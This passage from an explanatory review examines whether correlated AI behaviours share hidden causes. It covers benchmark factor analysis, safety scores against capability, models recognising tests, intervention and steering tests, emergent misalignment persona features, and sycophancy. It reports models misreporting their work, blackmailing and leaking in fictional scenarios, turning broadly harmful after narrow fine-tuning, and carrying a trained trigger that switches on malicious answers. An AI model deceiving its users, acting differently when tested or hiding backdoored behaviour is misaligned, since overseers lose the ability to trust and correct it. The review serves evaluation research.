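Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, found eight factors. They tested 60 models from 24 families on 44 tasks, and chose the number of factors by combining Kaiser's rule with a requirement that the factors explain 85% of the variance. Kaiser's rule keeps every factor with an eigenvalue above 1, which is lenient for a table of this shape because pure noise with 60 rows and 44 columns would typically produce more than a dozen such eigenvalues. Two language models helped to name the factors, which include long-document comprehension, social and ethical judgement, and graduate-level reasoning.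 Maimon and colleagues don't claim that eight is the only correct number, and they use "skill" only to describe how scores vary together.

The different factor counts are compatible, because a larger sample lets parallel analysis detect weaker factors and a more varied set of tasks gives it more factors to detect. Even in Kearns's five-factor solution, the largest factor accounted for 72% of the variance the five explained.

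Kearns argues that this dominant factor is largely a proxy for model size, as are the general factors in two earlier studies, one of which named its factor "artificial general ability". The logarithm of a model's parameter count accounts for 47% of the variation in the dominant factor. Kearns therefore proposes a statistical model in which size influences capabilities, and capabilities influence scores along an S-shaped curve, as in item response theory. In this statistical model, two factors of similar importance replace the dominant one, and they account for 41% and 36%.

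Adding size probably did not make the difference. Kearns also fitted a version with the S-shaped curve but without size, and still no single factor dominated, with the two largest accounting for 41% and 37%. Size also does not explain most of the agreement between tests, since the average rank correlation falls only from 0.64 to 0.48 after removing the part of each score that size predicts. A better measure of scale might explain more, because parameter count leaves out the amount of training data, which also varies.

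Whatever its source, the dominant factor is strong evidence that capability scores share causes across models. The percentages are a less reliable guide to its strength than they seem, because if the factor reflects model size, it would shrink in a sample of similarly sized models. A model's size also doesn't change from prompt to prompt, so it can't be the kind of cause the evaluator in the invented example is looking for.

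### Do more capable models score as safer?

In 2024, Ren and colleagues reported that many safety benchmarks correlate strongly with general capability, so ordinary gains in capability can be mistaken for progress on safety. They called this "safetywashing". More recent studies have found positive correlations, negative correlations, or none.

*PropensityBench* (2025) found almost no correlation between models' general language ability, measured by their LMArena ratings, and their safety, scored by their propensity for dangerous behaviour in simulated agent tasks. The correlation is about 0.10, so capability accounts for roughly 1% of the variation in safety. A weak overall correlation could still hide a shared cause that has opposite effects on different kinds of task.

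The way a benchmark is scored can change how strongly it correlates with other benchmarks. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, tested up to 22 models from nine organisations. In R-Judge, one of the benchmarks they used, a model labels records of an agent's actions as safe or unsafe. R-Judge scores correlate at 0.71 with scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, when accuracy on safe and on unsafe records is weighted equally, but the same answers give a correlation of 0.16 when only the safe records count. Under R-Judge's official score, a model that labelled every record unsafe would beat five of the 21 models with valid results.

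Higher capability can also accompany worse conduct. Wang and colleagues combined scores from MMLU and a second knowledge test. The combined score correlated at +0.60 with success on multi-step retail tasks, but at −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. If a hidden cause links capability to safety, it doesn't affect every safety score in the same direction.

Small samples also make correlations unreliable. Wang and colleagues saw an apparent trade-off between recognising safe records and declining harmful agent tasks in seven models, with a correlation of −0.64, but the correlation was +0.02 in 18 models. A quarter of random sets of seven drawn from those 18 have a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. Even the 18-model estimate ranges from −0.22 to +0.39 depending on which organisation is left out. Parallel analysis of five scores from these models retained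 no factors, and the researchers make no claim about hidden factors.

Some correlations between capability and safety may arise because a safety benchmark measures capability. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, compared how 53 models rank on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety. Model rankings on BBQ-accuracy, which is meant to measure social bias, resemble rankings on reasoning benchmarks more than rankings on other bias benchmarks. Companies often report BBQ-accuracy as their only measure of bias, so a chart of published bias scores against reasoning scores may largely compare two measures of reasoning. Overlapping definitions could then produce a correlation without any hidden link between reasoning and fairness.

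Desai and colleagues also found that benchmarks for the same safety concept often correlate only weakly, and that benchmarks for different capabilities correlate about as strongly as benchmarks for the same capability. In some cases, a shared format (such as multiple choice or free answers graded by a language model) affects the correlation more than a shared concept does. Their results support the existence of shared causes, but some of those causes are features of the tests, such as their format. They calculated margins of error by resampling whole model families, to allow for related models.

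### Measures of recognising a test

*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether evaluation awareness is a single trait, as evaluators often describe it, by comparing six measures across 37 open-weight models from seven families. The measures included how well a model tells test transcripts from real conversations, how well researchers can read the same distinction from its internal activations, and how much its compliance with harmful requests changes when the requests are framed differently. Only one of the 15 pairs of measures was significantly correlated.

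Models that were better at spotting test transcripts were less swayed by framing, with a strong correlation of −0.79. The correlation was −0.77 after adjusting for model size and −0.74 among instruction-tuned models (those trained further to follow instructions). With 15 pairs tested, we would expect about one significant result by chance at the 5% level, but chance would very rarely produce a correlation this large.

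It is less clear that the link has anything to do with awareness. Test prompts tend to look different from ordinary conversation, so a model can spot them by their format. Nayan and colleagues therefore used a controlled set of 5,733 prompts that includes tests written casually and real requests written like benchmark questions. They measured detection by the chance that a model rates a random test prompt as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 50%. The highest score was 71% on the original transcripts and 62% on the controlled set, from two different models. Gemma 2 9B fell from 68% to 51%. The correlation between scores on the two sets was −0.18, which was not significant.

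So the −0.79 supports the claim that a shared cause makes models both good at spotting test transcripts and hard to sway. That cause could be how thoroughly a developer does instruction tuning, since neither adjustment removes differences between developers. The sample also contains fewer distinct models than its size suggests, because each Qwen3 model appears twice, with reasoning on and with it off.

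The other 14 pairs are evidence against a single strong cause behind all six measures, but they don't rule out weaker links. With 32 to 36 models per comparison, a correlation has to reach about 0.35 to be significant. Noise makes that threshold harder to reach, and only 24 of the 37 models detected tests better than chance.

The framing results depended heavily on how the answers were graded. Nayan and colleagues tried four alternative framings on 35 models, which gives 140 possible effects. Only one was significant when they measured compliance by searching answers for keywords, compared with 21 when a language model graded the answers. Telling a model that the situation was real lowered average compliance by 5.8 percentage points under language-model grading, but the cruder keyword search detected a drop of only 0.6 points. The −0.79 depends on how much framing changes each model's compliance,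 so it would be worth recalculating with both sets of grades.

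## What can an intervention show that co-occurrence cannot?

The scores in the last section came from models as released, so researchers could only see which scores rose and fell together. An evaluator can also change something, such as a sentence in the prompt or the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes at each layer), and measure the effect on each behaviour. This directly tests the fixed proportions described earlier. If every influence on two behaviours acts through one hidden cause, a change that moves one must move the other in proportion.

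### The proportionality theorem

*A statistical test to reject the structural interpretation of a latent factor model* (VanderWeele and Vansteelandt, 2020) proves this for continuous scores. It uses the one-factor model from the last section, in which score i is its loading, λᵢ, times the factor, plus an error.

Let Z be anything outside the model, such as a treatment, and suppose Z has no connection with the scores except through the factor. The errors then average zero whatever the value of Z, so the average of score i is λᵢ times the average of the factor. Comparing two values of Z gives

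change in average score i = λᵢ × change in average factor

If a single factor causes every score, a treatment changes each score by that score's loading times the change in the factor, which is the same for every score. If two scores have loadings of 0.9 and 0.6, a treatment that raises the first by 0.3 must raise the second by 0.2. A treatment that raises one and leaves the other unchanged refutes the single causal factor, however well one factor fits the correlations.

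In the theorem, Z can be a treatment or a later outcome. The theorem holds even if something else influences both the factor and the outcome, so a researcher can apply it without adjusting for confounders.

VanderWeele and Vansteelandt applied it to a popular questionnaire on life satisfaction, in which people rate five statements from 1 to 7. One factor fits the answers well. In an earlier study of about 13,000 Americans, the most satisfied third were 26% less likely to die within four years than the least satisfied third. But while the risk ratio for four of the statements was between 0.72 and 0.85, it was 0.98, or practically no association, for "If I could live my life over, I would change almost nothing".

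The fifth statement might be a poorer indicator of the same factor, so the test scales each statement's difference between survivors and non-survivors by its loading. Among 12,135 people, the test statistic was 57. If there were a single causal factor, it would be about 4, and the probability of a result as extreme as 57 would be about 1 in 100 billion. A second test checks only whether the differences keep the same proportions across three or more groups, without estimating the loadings. With four groups formed from survival and earlier exercise habits, the statistic was 142, compared with an expected value of about 8 for a single causal factor.

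These results rule out a single "life satisfaction" factor that accounts for every link between the answers and mortality, but they don't determine what should replace it. The statements might reflect several factors, or something like age might affect one answer directly. VanderWeele and Vansteelandt still consider the questionnaire a useful summary of how people feel about their lives.

### A straight line for two yes-or-no behaviours

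For a two-state cause, the effects a₁ − a₀ and b₁ − b₀ take the place of the loadings. If a change to the prompt alters only c, the share of prompts on which the cause is present, then

- P(A) = a₀ + c(a₁ − a₀)
- P(B) = b₀ + c(b₁ − b₀)

As c varies, the pair of rates moves along a straight line with slope (b₁ − b₀)/(a₁ − a₀).

Suppose the hidden cause in the invented example is a mechanism that detects shortcuts, with the effects calculated in the three-behaviour solution (62.5 points on success and 80 on misreporting). The evaluator runs the prompts under three conditions, with the automatic checker's code hidden, partly visible (as in the original test) or fully visible. In a fourth condition, the code is partly visible and the model also sees a worked solution to a similar task.

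| Condition | Solves the task (A) | Misreports (B) | Implied c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code hidden | 0.3375 | 0.22 | 0.1 |
| Code partly visible | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.2 |
| Code fully visible | 0.525 | 0.46 | 0.4 |
| Worked solution added | 0.525 | 0.30 | 0.4 from A, 0.2 from B |

Misreporting rises by 0.08 and success by 0.0625 between the first two conditions, and by 0.16 and 0.125 between the second and third, so the slope is 1.28 both times. At that slope, the fourth condition would have a misreporting rate of 0.46, but its rate is 0.30. With 1,000 prompts per condition, each rate has a standard error of about 0.015, so chance is not a plausible explanation. Either there is no single two-state cause, or the worked solution also affects success in a way that doesn't go through that cause. The second explanation is the obvious one here, since examples help with tasks.

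Two conditions always lie on some line, so the test needs a third, unless the evaluator already knows the slope from other data.

### Common cause or direct influence

The slope can also separate explanations that fit the original table equally well. Suppose there is no hidden cause, solving a task leads the model to misreport, and showing the code only makes the model solve more tasks. In the original table, the model misreports in 1/2 of its successes and 1/6 of its failures, so each extra success would add 1/3 of a misreport on average, giving a slope of 0.33. If misreporting leads to success instead, and the code acts only on misreporting, the same reasoning gives a slope of 2.63.

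When the success rate rises from 40% to 52.5%, the misreporting rate should reach 34% if success causes misreports, 46% under the common cause above, and 63% if misreports cause success. The slope differs for other common causes. It is 1.17 for the rare trigger, which was present on 16% of prompts, and 0.75 for the common precondition, which was present on 60%.

### Causes that vary by degree

A cause with more than two states need not produce a straight line. State-trace analysis, a method from mathematical psychology, assumes only that neither measure falls as the hidden variable rises. Titz (2025) explains in *State-trace analysis meets personality measurement* that the two measures can then never move in opposite directions from one condition to another. In Titz's travel analogy, longer trips take more time at a steady speed, so distance and time might seem to be one variable. If a short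 trip takes longer than a long one, a second variable, such as traffic, must be involved.

The fourth condition passes this weaker test. It has more successes than the original condition and the same number of misreports, and it has the same number of successes as the third condition and fewer misreports. A graded cause could produce all four pairs if success responded to it at some levels and misreporting at others. *Evidence for a multidimensional account of cognitive and affective theory of mind* makes the general point that a factor which changes one task and not another is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence for two hidden variables. To rule out a graded cause, the evaluator would need a condition such as 55% success with 25% misreporting, where one rate is higher than in the original condition and the other is lower. This assumes that each condition moves the hidden variable in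 the same direction on every prompt. If a change raised it on some prompts and lowered it on others, a single cause could also produce that result.

### A randomised condition as a third indicator

Two behaviours are enough to identify a two-state cause if the evaluator can make the right kind of change. Suppose the evaluator tosses a coin for each prompt to decide whether the checker's code is partly or fully visible, and the code's visibility affects the behaviours only through the hidden cause. Once the state of the cause is known, the coin toss carries no further information about either behaviour. The toss therefore serves as a third indicator, although it influences the cause instead of resulting from it.

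Each condition has three free joint frequencies, which makes six. The unknowns are also six: two values of c, and the four rates a₁, a₀, b₁ and b₀. To solve for them, let d be the difference between the two values of c. The rise in success times the rise in misreporting is

0.125 × 0.16 = 0.02 = d²(a₁ − a₀)(b₁ − b₀)

The covariance of the two behaviours is 0.08 with the code partly visible and, if 36.15% of answers show both behaviours when it is fully visible, 0.12 in that condition. Each covariance is c(1 − c)(a₁ − a₀)(b₁ − b₀), so dividing by 0.02 removes the unknown effects:

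- c₁(1 − c₁) = 4d²
- c₂(1 − c₂) = 6d²

Subtracting the first equation from the second and dividing by d gives c₁ + c₂ = 1 − 2d. Since c₂ − c₁ = d, c₁ = (1 − 3d)/2. Substituting this into the first equation gives 25d² = 1, so d is 0.2 (the other solution, −0.2, only swaps the names of the two states). The cause is therefore present on 20% of prompts in one condition and 40% in the other. Dividing the rises of 0.125 and 0.16 by 0.2 recovers the effects of 62.5 and 80 points.

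Medical researchers use the same design for the problem of two imperfect tests described earlier. Lewis and Torgerson (2012), in *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals*, credit the design to Hui and Walter, who applied both tests in two populations with different rates of disease. *Latent class models for Echinococcus multilocularis diagnosis in foxes in Switzerland* gives the general rule that R tests need at least R/(2^(R−1) − 1) populations, so two tests need two populations and three tests need one.

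*Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations* lists three assumptions behind the design. The disease must be more common in one population than in the other, the tests must work equally well in both, and the tests must be independent once the disease status is known. The second assumption is doubtful for herds in different regions because the herds may differ in many ways. Randomising the prompts removes such differences, but the visible code could still change how the model behaves when the mechanism is off.

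The first assumption matters because, as Lewis and Torgerson warn, the method works poorly when the populations are similar. If showing the code raised c only from 0.20 to 0.22, success would rise by 1.25 percentage points. With 1,000 prompts per condition, the standard error of that difference is about 2.2 points, so the evaluator would be dividing by an estimate that is mostly noise.

With two conditions, estimating the unknowns takes all the data, so none is left to test the assumptions. A third condition adds three frequencies but only one unknown, which leaves two frequencies for testing. In the invented example, if 33.75% of answers solve the task when the code is hidden, the solution predicts that 22% will misreport and 11.9% will do both.

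### Changes that reach both behaviours by separate routes

Few changes to a prompt affect only one thing. Philosophers call an intervention fat-handed if it changes several variables at once. Eronen (2018), in *Causal Discovery and the Problem of Psychological Interventions*, argues that interventions on people's minds are usually fat-handed, and that researchers lack the tools to draw causal conclusions from them. Similarly, showing a model the checker's code might raise success by helping the model understand the task, and separately raise misreporting by prompting it to describe its work in the checker's terms.

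The rates of two behaviours can fall on a straight line even if the interventions affect each behaviour by a separate route. Suppose the evaluator mixes routine arithmetic and research questions in three different proportions. The three pairs of rates will lie on a line whatever happens inside the model, because each is a weighted average of the pair for arithmetic and the pair for research questions. *Multiple latent variables but functionally dependent output mappings* describes the same problem in face recognition experiments, where several hidden variables that always change together look like one. A line is better evidence of a shared cause when it passes through different kinds of conditions, such as visible code, a hint about the grading and a tighter time limit, because separate routes would have to keep the same proportions in each case.

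Varying several features independently also helps to show which one matters. In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi and colleagues randomly set 12 features for each run, so that a threat to replace the model, for instance, was no more common in runs with human oversight than in runs without it. Some features, such as the calendar date, had no strategic importance and gave a useful comparison. The paper reports effects as odds ratios, which make a rise from 1% to 2% about as large as one from 33% to 50%, whereas the straight-line test requires the plain rates.

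They also warn against tuning a scenario until the unwanted behaviour appears. If an evaluator rewrites a scenario containing a threat until the model misbehaves, and then removes the threat, misbehaviour will probably fall even if the threat had no effect, because the wording was chosen because it produced misbehaviour with the threat in place. To limit this bias, they tested each rewrite on random combinations of features.

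### Steering and ordinary use

An evaluator can try to act on the mechanism directly by steering, which means adding a chosen direction to the model's activations, or removing it from them, while the model runs. A common way to find a direction is to average the activations on examples that show a behaviour and subtract the average on examples that don't.

The direction can be an accident of the examples used to find it. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, looked for a direction that predicts whether a model will abandon a correct answer when the user objects. In a pilot with 52 conversations, a direction seemed to rank a conversation where the model gave in above one where it didn't 81% of the time. On questions not used to find the direction, the figure was 53%, about the same as guessing. The same method perfectly recovered a direction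 for whether the user had objected, so it could find a strong signal.

Suppose a well-tested direction raises both success and misreporting. According to Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, this establishes a "control handle" on the behaviours, but not that the direction is a variable the model itself uses. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a steering direction also isn't unique, because adding any of infinitely many other directions to it leaves the output unchanged, so behaviour alone can't identify the right one.

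In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) gave two models prompts whose examples either demonstrated a task, such as translation, or had their answers shuffled. Steering could restore much of the correct behaviour on the shuffled prompts, but the vectors they added were 26 and 77 times as long as the typical difference between the model's own activations on the two kinds of prompt. When they shortened the vectors to that typical length, the effect almost vanished. The result shows that steering can work by changing activations far more than the prompts themselves do. It doesn't show how often this happens, because they studied only one task and one layer per model, chosen because steering worked well there.

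An evaluator should therefore measure how strongly the direction is active on ordinary prompts, and keep the steering within that range. The evaluator can also test whether the rest of the model uses the edited value as the proposed mechanism would. Shih and colleagues also trained a model to track a state through a series of moves, then flipped part of its internal record of that state. The model's next step followed from the altered state in 80% of cases in one version of the task and 91% in another, compared with about 2% after control edits. If the evaluator's direction really represents "a shortcut is available", adding it on prompts without a shortcut might make the model look for one, but should not make it solve more tasks.

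Removal tests whether the behaviours depend on the direction. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats addition as evidence that a feature is sufficient in a given context, and removal as evidence that it is necessary for the inputs tested. In the invented example, removing the hidden cause from all 1,000 prompts should reduce successes from 400 to 275 and misreports from 300 to 140. The correlation should also disappear, leaving about 39 answers with both behaviours, the number expected if the two were independent. If the rates fall but the correlation remains, something else links the behaviours. If nothing changes, the direction may still matter in ordinary use, because another part of the model can produce the same effect when the direction is removed.

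### General damage

Removing almost any important direction can make a model worse at everything. A damaged model solves fewer tasks, and it may also misreport less, because a grader can only recognise a false account if it is coherent enough. Both rates then fall together, as they would if the evaluator had removed a shared cause. If adding the direction raises both rates, damage is a less likely explanation, because damage rarely helps a model solve tasks.

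Capability tests detect losses only in the capabilities they cover. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, steered seven behaviours in four models, using the strongest setting that appeared to lower scores by no more than 3 percentage points on any of three benchmarks. Of the 55 settings that involved any steering, 40 still changed the behaviour and stayed within the limit on fresh data. But accuracy on school mathematics problems, which were not used to choose the settings, fell by an average of 10 points, although the drop was clear in only 14 of 56 cases. If one of the two behaviours is a capability, the evaluator needs to test unrelated capabilities and should not use all of those tests to choose the steering strength.

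The evaluator can also increase the steering strength gradually. If the cause has two states, the pair of rates should move along the line towards (0.90, 0.94), where the cause is present on every prompt. If success starts to fall while misreporting keeps rising, the steering is no longer only changing how often the cause is present.

### Random directions

Steering in a random direction shows how much of an effect comes from merely disturbing the model. The random direction should disturb the model as much as the real one does. Giving them equal length doesn't guarantee this, because models are more sensitive in some directions than in others. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) therefore matches directions by how much they change the model's next-word probabilities on unrelated text. Raj used the same control and found that the real directions shifted behaviour by an average of 12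 percentage points, while the matched random ones had almost no effect.

Outperforming random directions is a weak test. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is nearly at right angles to any particular one, so the comparison rules out only generic disturbance. A stricter control builds a direction from the same examples after randomly swapping which member of each pair is labelled as showing the behaviour. Luo and colleagues tested a direction meant to reduce flattery in the model Qwen3-14B. None of 320 random directions had as large an effect, but four of 320 directions with swapped labels did, and the real direction narrowly failed the threshold set in advance. All four pointed nearly the same way as the real one, with cosines above 0.8 (1 means identical). Swapping labels often leaves much of the original direction in place, so Luo and colleagues recommend publishing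 these cosines with the result.

### Behaviours that should not move

Neither control rules out a direction with a real but very broad effect, such as making the model more confident in everything it writes. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) therefore recommends measuring behaviours that steering is not meant to change, as well as the target behaviour and general capability.

The joint frequencies can help an evaluator choose which other behaviours to measure when steering the suspected cause. If the cause has two states, and the behaviours it influences are independent of each other given its state, then each of those behaviours will correlate with all the others. A behaviour that is uncorrelated with both success and misreporting in ordinary runs should therefore stay at the same frequency when the evaluator steers the cause. A behaviour that shares the cause, such as discouraging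 the user from checking, should change in proportion to the changes in success and misreporting.

The effect of steering one behaviour on another has to be measured, because comparing the two behaviours' directions predicts it poorly. Raj steered each of the seven behaviours while measuring the other six, at seven depths in each model. The similarity of two directions weakly predicted whether steering one behaviour would raise or lower the other (a rank correlation of 0.29) and barely predicted the size of the effect (0.04).

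## What have experiments found when they looked for a shared mechanism inside models?

Researchers have looked for shared mechanisms mainly in two groups of behaviours. The first is the harmful behaviours that appear together after a model trains on a narrow set of bad examples. Several experiments have found internal features or components that influence many of these behaviours at once. The second is the ways models agree with and flatter users, which researchers can steer at least partly separately. Both groups also include contrary results.

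### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller dataset. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests paired with insecure code. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as suggesting violence as a way to make quick cash. Researchers call this spread from narrow training to unrelated behaviour "emergent misalignment".

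Pooling answers from before and after such training makes the harmful behaviours correlate, as pooling models from two developers did in an earlier example. The fine-tuning is a real common cause, but it may have strengthened one mechanism or several unrelated ones.

*Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff, 2026) compared 15 versions of GPT-4.1: three sizes, each in its original form, after training on either wrong trivia answers or insecure code, and after further training on correct examples. Across these versions, harmful answers, stated harmful intentions and the models' ratings of their own harmfulness correlated at 0.79 to 0.90. The researchers interpret this as a "shared underlying alignment state", but they measured only the models' answers, not the mechanisms behind them.

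The retraining results roughly test whether a single state drives both scores. If it does, retraining should bring both back down by about the same proportion. In the trivia models, retraining on correct answers cut the score for harmful intentions from 0.92 to 0.09, but the score for harmful answers only from 0.71 to 0.43. The scoring may explain this mismatch, because the harmfulness score uses the worst of ten answers to each question. If only 5% of answers were still harmful, about 40% of questions would have at least one harmful answer among the ten.

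### Persona features in GPT-4o

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the mechanism with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that describes a model's activations as a combination of a few active features from a large dictionary. Each feature has its own direction, so researchers can steer with it. The dictionary had 2.1 million features, learned from GPT-4o's activations on some of its original training text. The search went as follows:

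1. Fine-tune copies of GPT-4o on insecure code, or on bad advice in fields such as health, law and car maintenance.
2. Measure each feature's average activity on 44 test questions before and after fine-tuning, and keep the 1,000 features that increased most.
3. Steer the original model with each of these, and keep the ones that produce the most misaligned answers while leaving no more than 10% of answers incoherent.

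The strongest of the ten remaining features responds to quotations from morally questionable characters, and Wang and colleagues call it the "toxic persona" feature. Turning it up made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and turning it down suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned copies. How much it increased also distinguished every misaligned copy from every aligned one. It rose noticeably when only 5% of the training examples were bad, although the model still scored 0% on the misalignment test.

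This is strong evidence that several harmful behaviours share a mechanism, but that mechanism doesn't account for all of them. Steering with the toxic persona feature made the model recommend illegal acts more often without making it less accurate, whereas steering with a feature for sarcasm and satire did produce factual errors. OpenAI's follow-up, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, reports other features that become less active during fine-tuning. Turning these back up could realign the misaligned models, but turning down many of the most effective ones did little to misalign the original model. An evaluator who saw harmful behaviours occur together and inferred one hidden persona would have been right that they share a cause, but wrong that there was only one.

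Retraining also affected the original habit of writing insecure code and the wider misalignment differently. Training the insecure-code model on about 120 examples of secure code reduced misaligned answers to 0.1%, and a similar amount of correct health advice reduced them to 0.5%. After retraining, though, the model given health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one given secure code.

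Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open-weight models. Steering with a single feature produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in aligned models, and could return misaligned models almost to their original rates. The researchers searched a million web documents for text that activated these features and found many stories about villains and domination.

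### Character as a hidden cause

Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, propose that fine-tuning changes a stable disposition, or "character", that influences behaviour across many subjects. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B on answers written by a model that had been instructed to be evil, sycophantic or prone to fabrication. The fine-tuned models showed the same trait on subjects outside their training data. Those trained on the evil answers also became far more misaligned than models trained on ordinary bad advice, whose misalignment scores were near zero.

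General damage does not explain the difference. Scores on the MMLU knowledge test hardly changed in the evil models but fell in the models trained on bad advice. The near-zero misalignment from bad advice is surprising, though, because Su and colleagues took that dataset from Wang and colleagues, whose GPT-4o models became broadly misaligned.

Another experiment trained a model on 500 malicious answers to prompts that began with a trigger phrase, and 500 harmless answers to the same prompts without it. After training, the malicious trait appeared strongly with the trigger and stayed near its original level without it. An evaluator who tested a mixture of both kinds of prompt without knowing about the trigger would see malicious behaviours occur together, and would be right to suspect that something was switching them on.

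Su and colleagues built this switch themselves, however, and used one instruction to be evil to generate all the malicious training answers. The experiment shows that a model can learn such a hidden cause, but gives little idea of how often correlated behaviours have one. Su and colleagues also don't claim that character is the only latent variable behind misalignment.

### Shared attention heads

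Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, fine-tuned three copies of the 3-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports recommendations. For each copy, they found a direction in activation space that separates misaligned answers from aligned ones. They then tested the attention heads, which carry information from earlier parts of a text to later ones. They inserted the output of one head at a time from the fine-tuned copy into the original model and measured how far this moved the original's activations towards that direction.

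The researchers ranked 368 heads, and three were in the top five for all three copies. If the rankings were unrelated, even one head in common would occur about once in a thousand such comparisons. But the copies all started from the same weights, and the researchers derived all three directions from the same pairs of answers, which the medical copy had written. Some heads may strongly influence the layer the researchers examined, whatever the model learns. Ranking the heads of a harmlessly fine-tuned copy in the same way would help test this.

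Haseeb and Tahir next replaced the outputs of each copy's top five heads with those of the original model while the copy generated its answers. For comparison, they did the same with ten random sets of heads from the same layers.

| Fine-tuned on | Misaligned answers | After replacing the top five heads | After replacing random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
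| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The answers did not become less coherent, so the selected heads contribute to misalignment. For the medical copy, though, random replacement produced about a third of the reduction. The experiment used only nine questions, with 16 answers to each, and two of the five heads in each set were not common to all three copies.

The researchers tested the three shared heads alone by transplanting their outputs from one fine-tuned copy into another, then measuring how strongly the second copy favoured prewritten misaligned answers over aligned ones. On average, the transplanted outputs restored 59% to 119% of the effect of the second copy's own heads. This is better evidence of a shared mechanism than the overlap in rankings, because it compares what the heads do. An evaluator who inferred a shared mechanism from the three copies' similar answers would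 have been at least partly right, but three different sets of heads could also have produced those answers.

### Evidence against a single misalignment direction

The three datasets in that experiment all consist of advice. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) compared advice with code in fine-tuned versions of Olmo-3.1-32B. The misalignment directions for medical and financial advice were similar (cosine similarity 0.77), but those for medical advice and insecure code were almost unrelated (−0.04).

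Removing the medical model's own direction reduced its misaligned answers from 4.48% to 1.30%. Removing the insecure-code model's direction instead raised them to 15.28%. An evaluator who assumed a shared direction because both models gave malicious answers could have removed the insecure-code model's direction and more than tripled the medical model's rate of misaligned answers.

Wang and colleagues, by contrast, found the toxic persona feature in GPT-4o models trained on either code or advice. The two results may be compatible, because a direction calculated from average differences between answers can include their format as well as their harmfulness, whereas a sparse autoencoder is meant to separate the two. Two very different average directions could therefore share a weak feature. Li and colleagues found that changing the format of the training examples, for instance from advice to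 code, while keeping the content the same reduced misalignment by an average of 52.5%.

They also found that questions whose activations in the original model were closer to those of the training data received more harmful answers after fine-tuning. The average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73, although they first averaged the questions in groups of up to 20, which usually makes a correlation stronger. This suggests that two harmful behaviours could appear on the same prompts within one fine-tuned model because those prompts resemble the training data, even if no persona switches on and off.

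When Li and colleagues instead told the original models to act evil, distance was not consistently related to harmfulness, and in Gemma-3-27B the correlation was +0.69. They conclude that emergent misalignment differs from a general switch to an evil persona. This is a reasonable objection to the broadest version of the persona explanation, but it doesn't invalidate Wang and colleagues' steering results.

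*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that emergent misalignment depends on seemingly minor properties of the training data. At first, a handful of aligned examples seemed to realign the models almost immediately. After the researchers evened out such properties without changing the examples' meaning, the models could again go through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment. This may weaken the case for treating rapid realignment as evidence that training has switched off a single internal cause.

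### Sycophantic agreement, genuine agreement and praise

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them at the expense of accuracy. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) divides it into sycophantic agreement, in which a model repeats a user's false claim despite being able to give the right answer, and sycophantic praise. The paper compares both with genuine agreement, in which the model agrees with a true claim. Its main tests used arithmetic and simple factual questions that the model answered correctly when the user expressed no opinion.

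In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the directions for the two kinds of agreement were almost identical, with a cosine of 0.99. By layer 25, the cosine had fallen to 0.07. The direction for praise was nearly at right angles to both throughout. The researchers then steered each behaviour and measured the effect on the other two. These are the average changes across layers, in percentage points:

| Behaviour steered | Qwen3-30B: change in that behaviour | Qwen3-30B: largest change in another | Llama-3.1-8B: change in that behaviour | Llama-3.1-8B: largest change in another |
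|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic agreement | 16.6 | 1.0 | 7.1 | 0.6 |
| Genuine agreement | 8.7 | 0.4 | 7.6 | 2.2 |
| Praise | 9.3 | 0.4 | 38.8 | 7.9 |

The two kinds of agreement appear separate partly because of their starting rates. Before steering, the model agreed with practically every true claim and almost no false ones. Steering towards agreement could therefore increase only the sycophantic kind, and steering away from it could reduce only the genuine kind. A single agreement mechanism would have produced the same pattern. The result for praise doesn't have this problem, because praise had room to rise along with sycophantic agreement but hardly changed.

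Harder tests give better evidence that the two kinds of agreement are separable. On questions from TruthfulQA, the unsteered model agreed with users' misinformation in 49.8% of its outputs. Steering genuine agreement changed genuine agreement 2.9 times as much as any other behaviour, and steering sycophantic agreement changed sycophantic agreement 4.5 times as much as any other. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) steered a model away from sycophancy, which could have lowered both kinds of agreement. At the highest steering strength, sycophantic agreement fell to 9%, while agreement with correct factual statements was still 72%.

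Joint frequencies could not have shown whether genuine and sycophantic agreement share a mechanism. A user's claim is either true or false, so the two never occur in the same answer to a claim. Comparing whole models would have been misleading, because a model that agrees with everything scores high on both, which suggests a single agreement mechanism. The early layers offer some support for that conclusion, but the later layers and the steering results do not.

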